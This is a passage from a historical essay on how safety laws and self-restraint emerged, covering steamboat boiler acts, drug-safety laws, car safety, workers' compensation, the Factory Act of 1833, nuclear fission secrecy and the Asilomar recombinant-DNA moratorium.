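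The fire probably hurried Congress, but other disasters had come before it. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That figure looks too high. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number may include fires and collisions. Congress is also unlikely to have written a forty-three-section law in a month, and an association of engineers in Pittsburgh had petitioned for its passage.

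The new law fixed most of the faults on Burke's list. Inspectors now received a salary, and the fees went to the Treasury. One inspector examined hulls and another examined boilers. Inspectors had to test boilers every year at one and a half times the working pressure, half the margin that the Franklin Institute had recommended. An inspector could not relax a repair order from another district. Inspectors also licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke their licences, which was much easier than convincing a jury. Nine supervising inspectors, one for each district, met as a board and could write further rules without going back to Congress.

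Mashaw argues that these administrative changes did more good than the technical ones. The board first met within two months of its appointment and issued rules on subjects including fog signals and notices explaining how to use a life preserver. The following spring, inspectors in Cincinnati suspended the licences of pilots who had not sounded their bells and whistles often enough in fog before a collision.

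Steamboat deaths fell after the law, though by less than the inspectors reported. They counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before it and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after, but they took the earlier figure from newspapers, which tended to exaggerate. The more reliable estimates in Langlois and colleagues work out at about 900 explosion deaths on the western rivers from 1848 to 1852 and about 230 from 1853 to 1857, although people travelled nearly 50% farther in the second period. Not all of this fall was due to the law, because steamboats had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s. Explosions were more than 75% below the earlier trend in 1853, but only about 40% below it by 1860.

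The law also had two large gaps. First, it covered only passenger steamers, so ferries, tugs and freight boats stayed under the 1838 rules, even though they could collide with passenger boats. In 1853 the board asked Congress to include them, and in 1860 it was still complaining that Congress had not acted on its proposals. Second, the service had no head. Each supervising inspector ran a district, and the Treasury, which housed the board, had no authority over how the inspectors ran them.

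### The Sultana and the inspection service of 1871

The steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on 27 April 1865, carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. Its legal capacity was 376 passengers. *Written in Blood*, a Coast Guard history (Voulgaris, 2026), cites estimates of up to 1,800 deaths, more than on the Titanic. The boat had 76 life preservers and one lifeboat. The man who had repaired a damaged boiler at Vicksburg told the inquiry that the captain was in too much of a hurry to let him do the job properly.

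Inspectors already had the power to limit passenger numbers and order repairs, so the disaster was mainly a failure of enforcement. Congress did not pass the next steamboat law, *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives*, until fifteen months later. Its first section fined licensed pilots and engineers who unreasonably refused to work. Some of the other sections were useful. They required an extra safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, required inspection of freight boats, and banned inspectors from belonging to associations of steamboat owners, masters, pilots or engineers. None of the law's sixteen sections dealt with overcrowding.

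The larger reform came from officials. In 1870 the Treasury sent Congress a draft bill and a report by its chief of steamboat inspection, under the title *Security of life on steam vessels*. The resulting law, U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* (1871), put a supervising inspector-general in Washington in charge of all the districts and removed unqualified local inspectors. It also extended licensing to masters and chief mates, and required a life preserver or float for everyone aboard a passenger steamer.

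Owners who let the deck become overcrowded now faced a fine of $300. The government had been paying about $5 for each soldier it sent home by river, so the payment for sixty extra men would have covered the fine.

Central control did not guarantee good inspections. In June 1904 the General Slocum, an excursion steamer, burned in New York's East River and more than 1,000 people died, most of them women and children. According to Voulgaris, the boat had passed an inspection a month earlier although it lacked working fire equipment. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed the officers responsible, and new rules followed on fire hoses, lifejackets and metal bulkheads. The law had already required hoses and life preservers for over thirty years.

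### Sulfanilamide and proof of safety

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. The federal law of 1906 dealt mainly with adulteration and false labels. In 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped draft a replacement and put together an exhibition of products the old law could not stop, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Journalists called the exhibition the Chamber of Horrors. Women's organisations campaigned for the bill, but drug makers and newspapers that depended on their advertising opposed it. After four years Congress had not passed it.

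In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors had been prescribing safely as tablets and powder. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining stock, but they could legally seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The agency could not have seized it if the label had said "solution".

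Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The disaster affected both when the law passed and what it said. After the deaths, Congress added the main new power over medicines, a requirement that companies show a drug to be safe before selling it, to a bill that had been before it for five years. The requirement had a weakness, because a company could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally sixty days.

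### Frances Kelsey and proof that drugs work

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. The drug was already on sale in dozens of countries, and doctors abroad were giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had just joined the FDA. She thought the safety data were poor. When she later learned that the drug could damage adults' nerves, she wanted to know what it might do to a fetus. Merrell repeatedly pressed her to approve it. Each time, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day review period.

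By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug affected about 10,000 children or more, according to the blog post *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*. The post slightly overstates the case when it says Kelsey's caution spared the United States. Merrell had already given samples to more than a thousand American doctors in what it called a trial, and the FDA later identified 17 American children with the defects.

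Kelsey was an official using a power Congress had created in 1938. No campaign had asked her to refuse the drug, and the new law came later. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mostly over their prices, and had introduced a bill in April 1961. By June 1962 a Senate committee had removed many of its stronger provisions. Kefauver's staff then gave Kelsey's story to a reporter at the Washington Post, which published it on 15 July. Congress restored some of the provisions and passed the bill unanimously, and President John Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

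The law required companies to show through controlled studies that a drug worked. It also ended automatic approval and required researchers to get patients' consent to experimental drugs, with some exceptions. The efficacy requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. It was included because Kefauver had been arguing that patients were paying high prices for drugs that did nothing. The final law left out his main measure on prices, which would have made companies license their patents to competitors.

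### Ralph Nader and General Motors

By the mid-1960s cars were killing nearly 50,000 Americans a year, but usually only one or two at a time, so no single crash compared with the Moselle disaster. Manufacturers and police generally blamed the drivers. Some researchers had argued since the 1940s that car makers should design interiors so that people could survive a crash. In 1964 Congress required safety standards for the cars the federal government bought. The next year a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on traffic safety, with a young lawyer named Ralph Nader as an unpaid adviser.

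Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. Its first chapter argued that the rear suspension of General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair made the car likely to go out of control. GM hired private detectives, who followed Nader and asked acquaintances about his politics and sex life. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* also reports that the detectives arranged for women to try to entrap him, though GM denied this. When the surveillance became public, it looked like an attempt to intimidate someone who had testified to Congress. GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Ribicoff's subcommittee in front of television cameras on 22 March 1966, and the book became a bestseller.

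President Lyndon Johnson had already sent Congress a car safety bill on 2 March, a few days before the surveillance became national news. That bill would have allowed the government to set standards for new cars, while the final version required it to. No member of either house voted against the final version, and Johnson signed it on 9 September. A law was already likely before the scandal, which seems to have made it stronger.

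The Corvair may not have deserved its reputation. In 1972 the new safety agency reported that the early models handled no worse than comparable cars, a finding that Nader disputed. Some of the publicity for federal standards came from the Corvair, though the case for them did not depend on this one car.

### Does the sequence hold?

In each case, harm was followed by publicity and then by a law based at least partly on an existing proposal. The table compares how long each proposal had been before Congress with how quickly the law followed the event that drew public attention.

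| Law | Earlier proposal or law | Years before the law passed | Event that drew attention | Time from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Bill after the Aetna, 1824 | 14 | Moselle explosion | 10 weeks |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Senate committee bill, 1840 | 12 | Henry Clay fire | 5 weeks |
| Steamboats, 1871 | Board's request for wider coverage, 1853 | 17 | Sultana explosion | almost 6 years |
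| Medicines, 1938 | First draft, 1933 | 5 | Sulfanilamide deaths | 8 months |
| Medicines, 1962 | Kefauver's bill, 1961 | 1 | Kelsey story | 12 weeks |
| Cars, 1966 | Standards for government cars, 1964 | 2 | GM hearing | 24 weeks |

When a bill has already been drafted, Congress can act while people are still angry. After the Farmington mine explosion, too, legislators could start from a bill that was only months old. But the table includes only cases that ended in a law, so it may make the pattern look more reliable than it is.

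Safety rules did not quickly follow the burning of the steamboat Lexington, which killed 139 people in Long Island Sound in January 1840. The fire received a lot of publicity, and a print of it was a bestseller, according to the New England Historical Society. That same year, the Senate commerce committee recommended many of the technical rules that Congress would eventually adopt, but Congress did not act on them until 1852. It had already passed a steamboat law in 1838, which may have made the problem seem settled. Steamboat owners were also petitioning against that law, arguing that their boats were already becoming safer. Later estimates of deaths per mile give their claim some support.

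The Sultana fits the theory poorly for a different reason: the deadliest disaster led to the slowest response. The steamboat exploded the day after soldiers killed Abraham Lincoln's assassin, when newspapers were busy with other news, and at the end of a war that had killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Publicity seems to have mattered more than the number of deaths. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought that legislators responded less to total losses than to "the shock of individual disasters". White likewise attributes the steamboat laws to a fear of sudden, random death. This helps explain why car crashes could kill more than a million Americans by the mid-1950s without leading to a national safety law.

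Uncertainty about what caused boiler explosions also delayed the first steamboat law. In 1832 a House committee doubted that Congress knew enough to prescribe how to build steamboats. That doubt was reasonable before the Franklin Institute had finished its experiments, but less so by 1838. Mashaw finds little evidence that doubts about the law's constitutionality contributed much to the delay, though some historians have blamed them.

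It is harder to say why the first laws were so weak. The reason is partly practical, since no federal agency had any expertise in boilers in 1838 and Congress had to use existing officials, who were judges and customs collectors. Opposition also mattered, and a legislature that needs to be seen to act may settle for whatever can pass. Congress could have included the Franklin Institute's pressure test in the 1838 law but chose not to. The 1966 law required car companies to tell owners about safety defects, but Congress did not make them pay for the repairs until 1974.

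Later laws could be stronger partly because earlier ones had set up bodies whose staff were responsible for noticing the gaps. The steamboat board reported every year on what its powers did not cover. FDA officials spent decades dealing with gaps in the 1906 law and then helped to draft its replacement. The 1838 steamboat law created no such body, so Congress had to ask the commissioner of patents to find out why the law was failing.

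## Did employers and business interests drive reform themselves?

Railway companies, steamboat owners and drug makers mostly fought the safety laws that Congress passed. American factories better support the view that businesses made technology safer on their own initiative. Managers ran most of the safety work there, and some of the biggest companies were the first to start. Employers also lobbied for workers' compensation, the law that did most to encourage this work. It required employers to pay for injuries at work, whoever was at fault.

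### Safety from the top down

Jason Crawford argues in *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, an essay for the website The Roots of Progress, that management led efforts to make American factories safer while workers took little interest. Most of his evidence comes from Aldrich's *Safety First* (1997). In the last two decades of the nineteenth century, only eleven of the more than 50,000 recorded strikes in the building and coal trades were directly about safety. Coal miners also struck at least six times against safety measures, five times to oppose a new safety lamp and once for the right to smoke in the mine at lunch.

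US Steel and DuPont began safety programmes before the states passed compensation laws. When companies introduced machine guards, goggles and set ways of doing each job, many workers resented them. The equipment was a nuisance, older men disliked being told how to work, and some thought caution was unmanly. Companies had to win workers over with training, team contests, and cartoons about characters such as Otto Nobetter. Crawford concludes that safety will rarely come from the bottom up, because people notice a small daily inconvenience more than the rare disaster it prevents.

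Injuries fell dramatically in the industries that Aldrich could measure.

| Industry or company | Fall in injury rate | Injuries per million hours, first year | Injuries per million hours, last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 96% | 43.2 (in 1912) | 1.9 (in 1937) |
| Portland cement | 96% | 97.0 (in 1909) | 4.3 (in 1939) |
| Steel | 88% | 80.8 (in 1907) | 9.7 (in 1939) |
| Paper and pulp | 67% | 46.3 (in 1920) | 15.2 (in 1939) |

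Safety departments were responsible for only part of the fall in injuries. Workers also changed jobs less often and worked shorter weeks, both of which reduce accidents. After allowing for these changes, Aldrich estimates that safety technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7 per cent a year from 1926 to 1945, enough to roughly halve them over the period.

The steel companies may deserve more credit for acting early. Elsewhere Aldrich gives the industry's injury rate as 44.1 for 1910 to 1913. If that is comparable with the 80.8 for 1907, about half of the improvement came before most compensation laws could have had much effect. But the early data are patchy, and the two figures may cover different plants.

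### The price of an injury

Under the old law, an injured worker had to sue and prove that the employer's negligence had caused the accident. Even then, the employer could use the three defences that had limited what railways paid for brakemen's injuries: assumption of risk, the fellow-servant rule (for accidents caused by a colleague) and contributory negligence (any carelessness by the injured worker). Assumption of risk could be especially harsh, because a worker who reported a missing guard and then went back to the machine on the employer's orders could lose the case for having known about the danger.

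Crawford cites an estimate that only one in eight workers who sued received anything. In *The Irony of Reform*, a study of large employers' influence on safety laws, Fishback (2006) reports that lawyers took 25 to 40 per cent of what successful workers won.

Under workers' compensation, workers gave up the right to sue, and employers paid a fixed benefit for each injury whether or not they had been negligent. The benefit was at most two-thirds of lost wages, and because of a weekly maximum, many workers got much less. Germany introduced this system in 1884, Britain in 1897, and most American states in the 1910s.

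The cost to employers of a worker's death rose from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand, and some insurance premiums rose fivefold. Employers also had less to gain from fighting claims, since they would usually have to pay anyway, so preventing accidents became the main way to save money.

Large companies set up safety departments staffed with engineers, who enclosed moving parts and designed locks that kept a machine from starting until its guard was in place. They also redesigned power levers so that an accidental bump would switch the machine off instead of on. Ford's engineers improved their tools and gave the blueprints to the toolmakers, and eventually manufacturers sold machines with guards as standard. Companies also began to study their accidents instead of blaming carelessness. One steel company found that workers in their first thirty days had accidents at twelve times the average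 rate, which was a good reason to train them.

Insurers had a similar incentive because they paid the claims. They inspected factories, researched hazards and passed what they learned from one client on to others. This was useful because the states typically had fewer than one inspector for every thousand workshops.

Small companies provide a rough test of how much financial incentives mattered. Large companies often paid their own claims, so each accident they prevented saved them money. Small ones bought insurance, and their premiums at first depended mostly on their industry. Insurers later tied premiums partly to each employer's accident record. Aldrich reports that the new laws had little effect on small companies. If growing wealth or better engineering had been enough to make factories safe, small factories should have improved too, although small companies would also have found it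 harder to afford a safety engineer.

### Why employers wanted to pay more

Employers supported a law that raised their costs because the old system was becoming expensive and unpredictable. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, trace this to changes in the first decade of the twentieth century. Unions had been pressing state legislatures to restrict the three defences. The number of states with laws restricting them for non-railway workers rose from seven in 1900 to 23 by 1911. Over the same years, the number of non-railway workplace accident cases reaching state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490. Spending on accident and liability insurance more than tripled after inflation.

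In Washington state, legislators rejected bills to weaken employers' defences against injury suits, but the state supreme court weakened them anyway. A 1902 decision stopped employers who had broken a safety law from arguing that the worker had assumed the risk. In 1905 the court held that employers had to provide every safeguard necessary to prevent accidents, and that a machine that had caused an accident must have lacked a necessary safeguard. By 1910 liability insurance even for a new model plant with every safety device cost $1.50 per $100 of payroll, more than three times the earlier rate of 45 cents.

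Much of this money never reached the injured. After Ohio tightened its liability law in 1910, payments to married men in the county around Cleveland rose by about 16 per cent, while an Aetna representative told a state commission that premiums had risen by 100 to 500 per cent.

Many employers had tried to set up a private version of workers' compensation, in which workers waived the right to sue in exchange for guaranteed benefits. Courts refused to enforce these agreements if the worker had signed before the accident, so employers needed legislation. Under a compensation law they would pay more often, but they could predict the cost and recover some of it through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor found that non-union coal miners lost as much in wages as they gained in expected benefits, while union miners and building workers lost much less. Even the non-union miners may have been better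 off, since they had been unable to buy as much accident insurance as they wanted.

Insurers expected workers' compensation to bring them more business, as long as the states did not set up their own insurance funds. In 1920 they collected $114 million in workers' compensation premiums, nearly three times what Fishback and Kantor estimate they had lost in liability business.

The unions were slower to agree. At first the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main national federation, wanted to abolish the three defences and let workers sue. Its leaders thought business controlled politics and that workers would do better by organising than by relying on government. But the liability laws disappointed them because many injured workers still got nothing, and insurers and lawyers took a large share of what employers paid. The AFL changed its position in 1909. Its president, Samuel Gompers,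 had studied the German system and, according to Aldrich, was impressed by how it had made businesses take an interest in safety.

The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed compensation in 1911, and more than forty states had passed laws by 1921. New York's highest court had struck down a compulsory law in 1911, so most states let employers choose whether to join. However, employers that stayed out lost all three defences, which put pressure on them to join.

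Employers were therefore important supporters of the reform, but partly because they wanted relief from a problem that unions, injured workers and judges had created for them. Differences between states fit this account. Fishback and Kantor compared when each state adopted workers' compensation, holding other influences constant. States with strong unions tended to adopt it sooner, and union strength had a larger relative effect than anything else they measured. States that had already restricted employers' legal defences also adopted it sooner, as did those with larger and more productive manufacturers. The level of danger in a state's factories made little difference.

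Employers and unions still fought over how much injured workers should receive in compensation. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* found that employers in dangerous industries held benefits down while organised labour helped to raise them.

### What the strike count misses

Crawford is right that workers rarely struck over safety in this period, but unions did more than organise strikes. Fishback's 2006 study examined when states passed their first coal mine safety laws, mostly between 1869 and the 1890s. States with more local coal unions passed them earlier. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between states) in the number of union chapters raised the chance of a state passing a law in a given year by 40 to 47 per cent. The average size of the mines made almost no difference. Large coal companies later seem to have limited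 the laws' scope, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

Coal unions helped win safety laws in roughly the same decades when their members almost never struck for safety. The strikes over lamps are less surprising given that a safety lamp usually gave less light than an open flame and most miners were paid by the ton, so poor light could reduce their pay. In 1969, however, coal miners struck over a health hazard and changed West Virginia's law in three weeks.

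Crawford's argument fits factories better. Fishback found that states with larger factories appointed factory inspectors earlier, while union strength had no clear effect. Reformers may have been targeting large employers, or large employers may have wanted rules that would cost their smaller competitors more. Fishback thinks the second explanation fits the inspection laws better, but the figures are also consistent with the first. Inspection was often weak.

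There is also some evidence that employers improved conditions before regulation. The US Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* quotes a state labour bureau that found mill owners improving ventilation and fire escapes in the late 1880s, several years before the state passed an inspection law in 1894. Massachusetts had employed factory inspectors since 1879, so these owners may have seen regulation coming.

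Even in factories, managers needed a reason to start improving safety. Crawford gives much of the credit to reformers, especially Crystal Eastman. Her *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) examined every fatal work accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, in the year to June 1907. There were 526 deaths, 195 of them in steel mills. Eastman interviewed workers, foremen, superintendents and the families of the dead. She pointed to missing safety equipment, poor warning systems and training, long hours, and the speed that employers demanded, rather than to carelessness, which employers and many workers commonly blamed. She concluded that preventing accidents depended above all on the will of the employer.

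In Crawford's account, Eastman and other reformers helped change the law, and the law led companies to create safety departments. So company leaders directed safety inside the factory, but the pressure on them came largely from outside. Crawford suggests that large companies moved first partly because they were the most visible and had the most to lose from bad publicity. The journalist William Hard, for example, had attacked the steel industry in an article called "Making Steel and Killing Men".

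Crawford may give the reformers slightly too much credit. Fishback and Kantor conclude that reformers influenced the details of compensation laws, such as benefit levels, more than whether states adopted them. The National Civic Federation, which brought together leaders of large corporations and conservative unions, was working on a compensation bill from 1908, two years before Eastman's book came out. But Eastman's findings probably mattered in court as well as in legislatures. Fishback thinks that once her findings became widely known, more injured workers would have won compensation even under the old system.

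### The Factory Act and the water mills

Some companies may support a safety law because it will hurt their competitors. The best-known example is Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited children aged nine to thirteen to eight hours of work a day. Earlier acts were not effectively enforced, but this one created government inspectors. Historians have usually credited workers' organisations and humanitarian campaigners for the act.

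The economist Howard Marvel disagreed, arguing in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that the Act served the largest textile manufacturers. Their mills mostly ran on steam and relied less on children. Smaller mills often used water wheels, which stopped in droughts and floods, and their owners wanted children to work long hours afterwards to catch up. The Reform Act of 1832 had just brought more manufacturers into Parliament, according to Jane Takes On History's summary of the argument, *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020). In Marvel's view, they used their new power to raise the smaller mills' costs.

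Several facts support this. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) reports that, judging from individual districts and factories, children's share of the workforce in 1835 was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. The Peel Web, a history site, says that manufacturers giving evidence to a royal commission had suggested the inspectors. Marvel also found that smaller mills received a disproportionate share of the penalties.

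The penalties are weak evidence, however, because small mills may have broken the law more often. *Jane Takes On History* says that Marvel was unsure which explanation was right. An older account, *The Industrial Revolution*, describes the small mills and water mills as the worst in every respect and already dying out. That would explain the penalties without any plot against them.

The text of the law also counts against Marvel's argument. The fifth section of UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* made special provision for time lost through too little or too much water, which would be surprising if the law was meant to ruin water mills, though its supporters may have needed the votes. The law was also not very effective at burdening the large manufacturers' competitors, if that was their aim. According to UK Parliament, the four inspectors were far too few to cover 4,000 mills, and many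 owners evaded the law.

Marvel's theory may still help explain why Parliament passed an enforceable law in 1833 and why some manufacturers accepted it, but it does much less to explain why child labour was on the agenda. Public agitation had probably begun long before the large manufacturers gained their new seats, with a 1796 report by Manchester's Board of Health on the health of families in the city.

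Manufacturers could also have had a shared interest in regulation, without wanting to harm anyone. Moos (2021), in *The political economy of state regulation*, argues that the Factory Acts solved a coordination problem. Each mill had a reason to overwork its employees, but if every mill did so, workers' health would deteriorate and all the mills would suffer. A law could help employers as a group even though each would have preferred to be exempt.

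### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle turned this kind of alliance into a general theory. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that some industry representatives were worried the council would succeed in removing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for a day. The Baptists' support makes the laws respectable, while the bootleggers help fund the political effort behind them.

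In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the Baptists may be satisfied with a law's general principle, but the bootleggers care about its details. For example, the bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking.

Yandle's favourite case is the American clean air law of 1977, which required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, expensive devices that remove sulphur from smoke. Even stations that burned low-sulphur coal had to install them, so western mines lost much of the advantage of their cleaner coal. Most environmental groups supported the law, as did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal. The United Mine Workers, whose members worked in the eastern mines, also supported it, so a union can be a bootlegger too.

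Yandle's theory also fits Diamond Match's support for the white phosphorus ban and some railways' interest in a coupler law, since both laws would impose costs on competitors. But Diamond supported the ban only after reformers had documented poisoning among its own workers. Yandle argues that a lasting regulation needs both campaigners and businesses that benefit from it, so finding a company that profited from a law does not show that the campaigners were unnecessary.

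Bootleggers are also too easy to find in hindsight, because almost any rule costs some companies less than others. Yandle jokes that they seem to be everywhere once you know the theory. The evidence is better if a company lobbied for the law beforehand and the law's details suited it in ways that the public purpose does not explain. The scrubber rule meets this test fairly well, because a limit on emissions would have let power stations choose cleaner coal instead of installing scrubbers. The 1833 Act meets it less well, because one of its details helped the mills it was supposedly meant to hurt.

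## Have developers restrained themselves, and did it work?

Employers backed workers' compensation when lawsuits and tougher liability laws were already costing them money. A better test of whether developers restrain themselves is what they did before a technology had hurt anyone. Developers have rarely shown restraint that early, and the best-known cases involve university scientists rather than companies. Industries have more often set up safety programmes after a disaster, and the results have varied widely.

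### A search for precedents

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke (2021) looked for cases in which private actors had worked together to limit a technology's risks to other people, with little government involvement. Loke, a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, started with 20 possible cases from internet searches, the academic literature and colleagues. Loke spent an hour or two on each, then scored it on whether private actors had led it, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Seven scored well, and Loke found enough information to study six of them.

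The two most successful efforts at self-restraint were physicists' attempt to keep nuclear research from Germany and biologists' caution over genetic engineering. Most of the others were also in biology. Such efforts seemed more likely when the danger was prominent, the field was small and respected scientists took part. The threat of regulation also helped, as did having someone who could control access, such as a journal editor or a large customer. For example, four companies held 80 per cent of the market for synthetic DNA, and their big drug company customers pressed them to screen orders.

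Loke calls the scores highly subjective and warns that it is hard to generalise from so few cases, many of them from one field. Loke also searched for attempts at restraint, so we can't use the results to estimate how often developers saw a danger and carried on. Loke thinks self-restraint is rare mostly because powerful dual-use technologies are rare and governments developed many of them. That may be true of atomic bombs, but the railways, match makers and drug companies all had hazards they could have reduced, and most of them delayed doing so.

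### Szilard's secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled to England from the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a particle could make a nucleus emit two more particles, each of those could set off another nucleus, and so on. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. Some also suspected he wanted the patent for money.

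By early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. This could start a chain reaction if the split released enough new neutrons. Szilard, now in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, but Fermi answered "Nuts!" and dismissed the idea.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. According to Weart's summary of the letter, Szilard wrote that perhaps somebody should take steps, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls being more definite, telling Joliot that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

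The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority, and the journal delayed printing.

Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, so it could still be kept secret. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose delaying publication. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington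 agreed to cooperate, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted the plan would work.

Joliot refused, and his group's refusal was enough to end the plan. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, and if others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power. They had read a news release that wrongly said a group in Washington had already announced their result. On 7 April they sent their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission for publication. It appeared on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about uranium.

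The second attempt went better, mainly because of the war. Szilard withheld a paper of his own in February 1940. That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but the head of their group, George Pegram, eventually told Fermi to keep the result secret. The government would not help. When its uranium committee met in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

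Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began writing to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that they send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. In the middle of the month, two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed towards plutonium, without realising what it implied. Other physicists protested against the publication, which helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. The editors agreed to Breit's plan, and within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

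The secrecy probably did some good. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement of carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secrecy also kept that measurement from the British, who thought carbon unpromising. And according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that fission papers had become scarce in the Physical Review, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder.

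The physicists restrained themselves without pressure from a union, a campaign or a threatened law, which counts against the view that restraint always needs such pressure. But they were trying to keep a weapon from an enemy, and they did not slow their own research. Szilard was urging the American government to support it.

### From the moratorium to Cambridge City Council

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected.

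In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. At the time, nobody had fallen ill from the work, and Congress had no bill before it to regulate the experiments. The scientists were not trying to keep the government out, since their letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

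About 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They recommended that most experiments go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Several prominent scientists, including James Watson, voted against the recommendations.

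The organisers had limited the meeting to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which scientists had no special authority to settle and were unlikely to settle in four days. The narrow scope made agreement easier but excluded some of the most serious dangers. At the time, the Soviet Union was starting a large secret biological weapons programme that would use the new techniques.

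Loke says avoiding outside regulation was a large motive for the conference. This seems truer of the conference than of the moratorium. At Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if somebody got hurt, and some participants argued that if they could not agree on rules, politicians would write them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978. Biologists lobbied against them, and none became law.

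The NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, but the guidelines applied only to research it funded. On the evening the NIH announced them, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's and MIT's plans for recombinant DNA research. The city then set up a review board of residents. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the board met twice a week that autumn, questioned Harvard and MIT scientists and held public debates. If the board could not agree on rules the city council would accept, the city might ban the research.

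In February 1977 the council allowed the work but added requirements of its own, including a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. The ordinance covered everyone in the city, including any company that might set up there. Several other university towns also wrote or debated rules. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

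No one can say how many people the precautions protected. The experiments proved safer than many had feared, but the scientists were probably right to be careful before they knew that. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s. The scientists also gave up less by holding back than most companies would. They risked losing time and credit for discoveries, but hardly anyone was yet selling products made this way. Genentech, the company that did most to start the industry, was founded in April 1976, nearly two years after the moratorium began.

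### Volvo's belt

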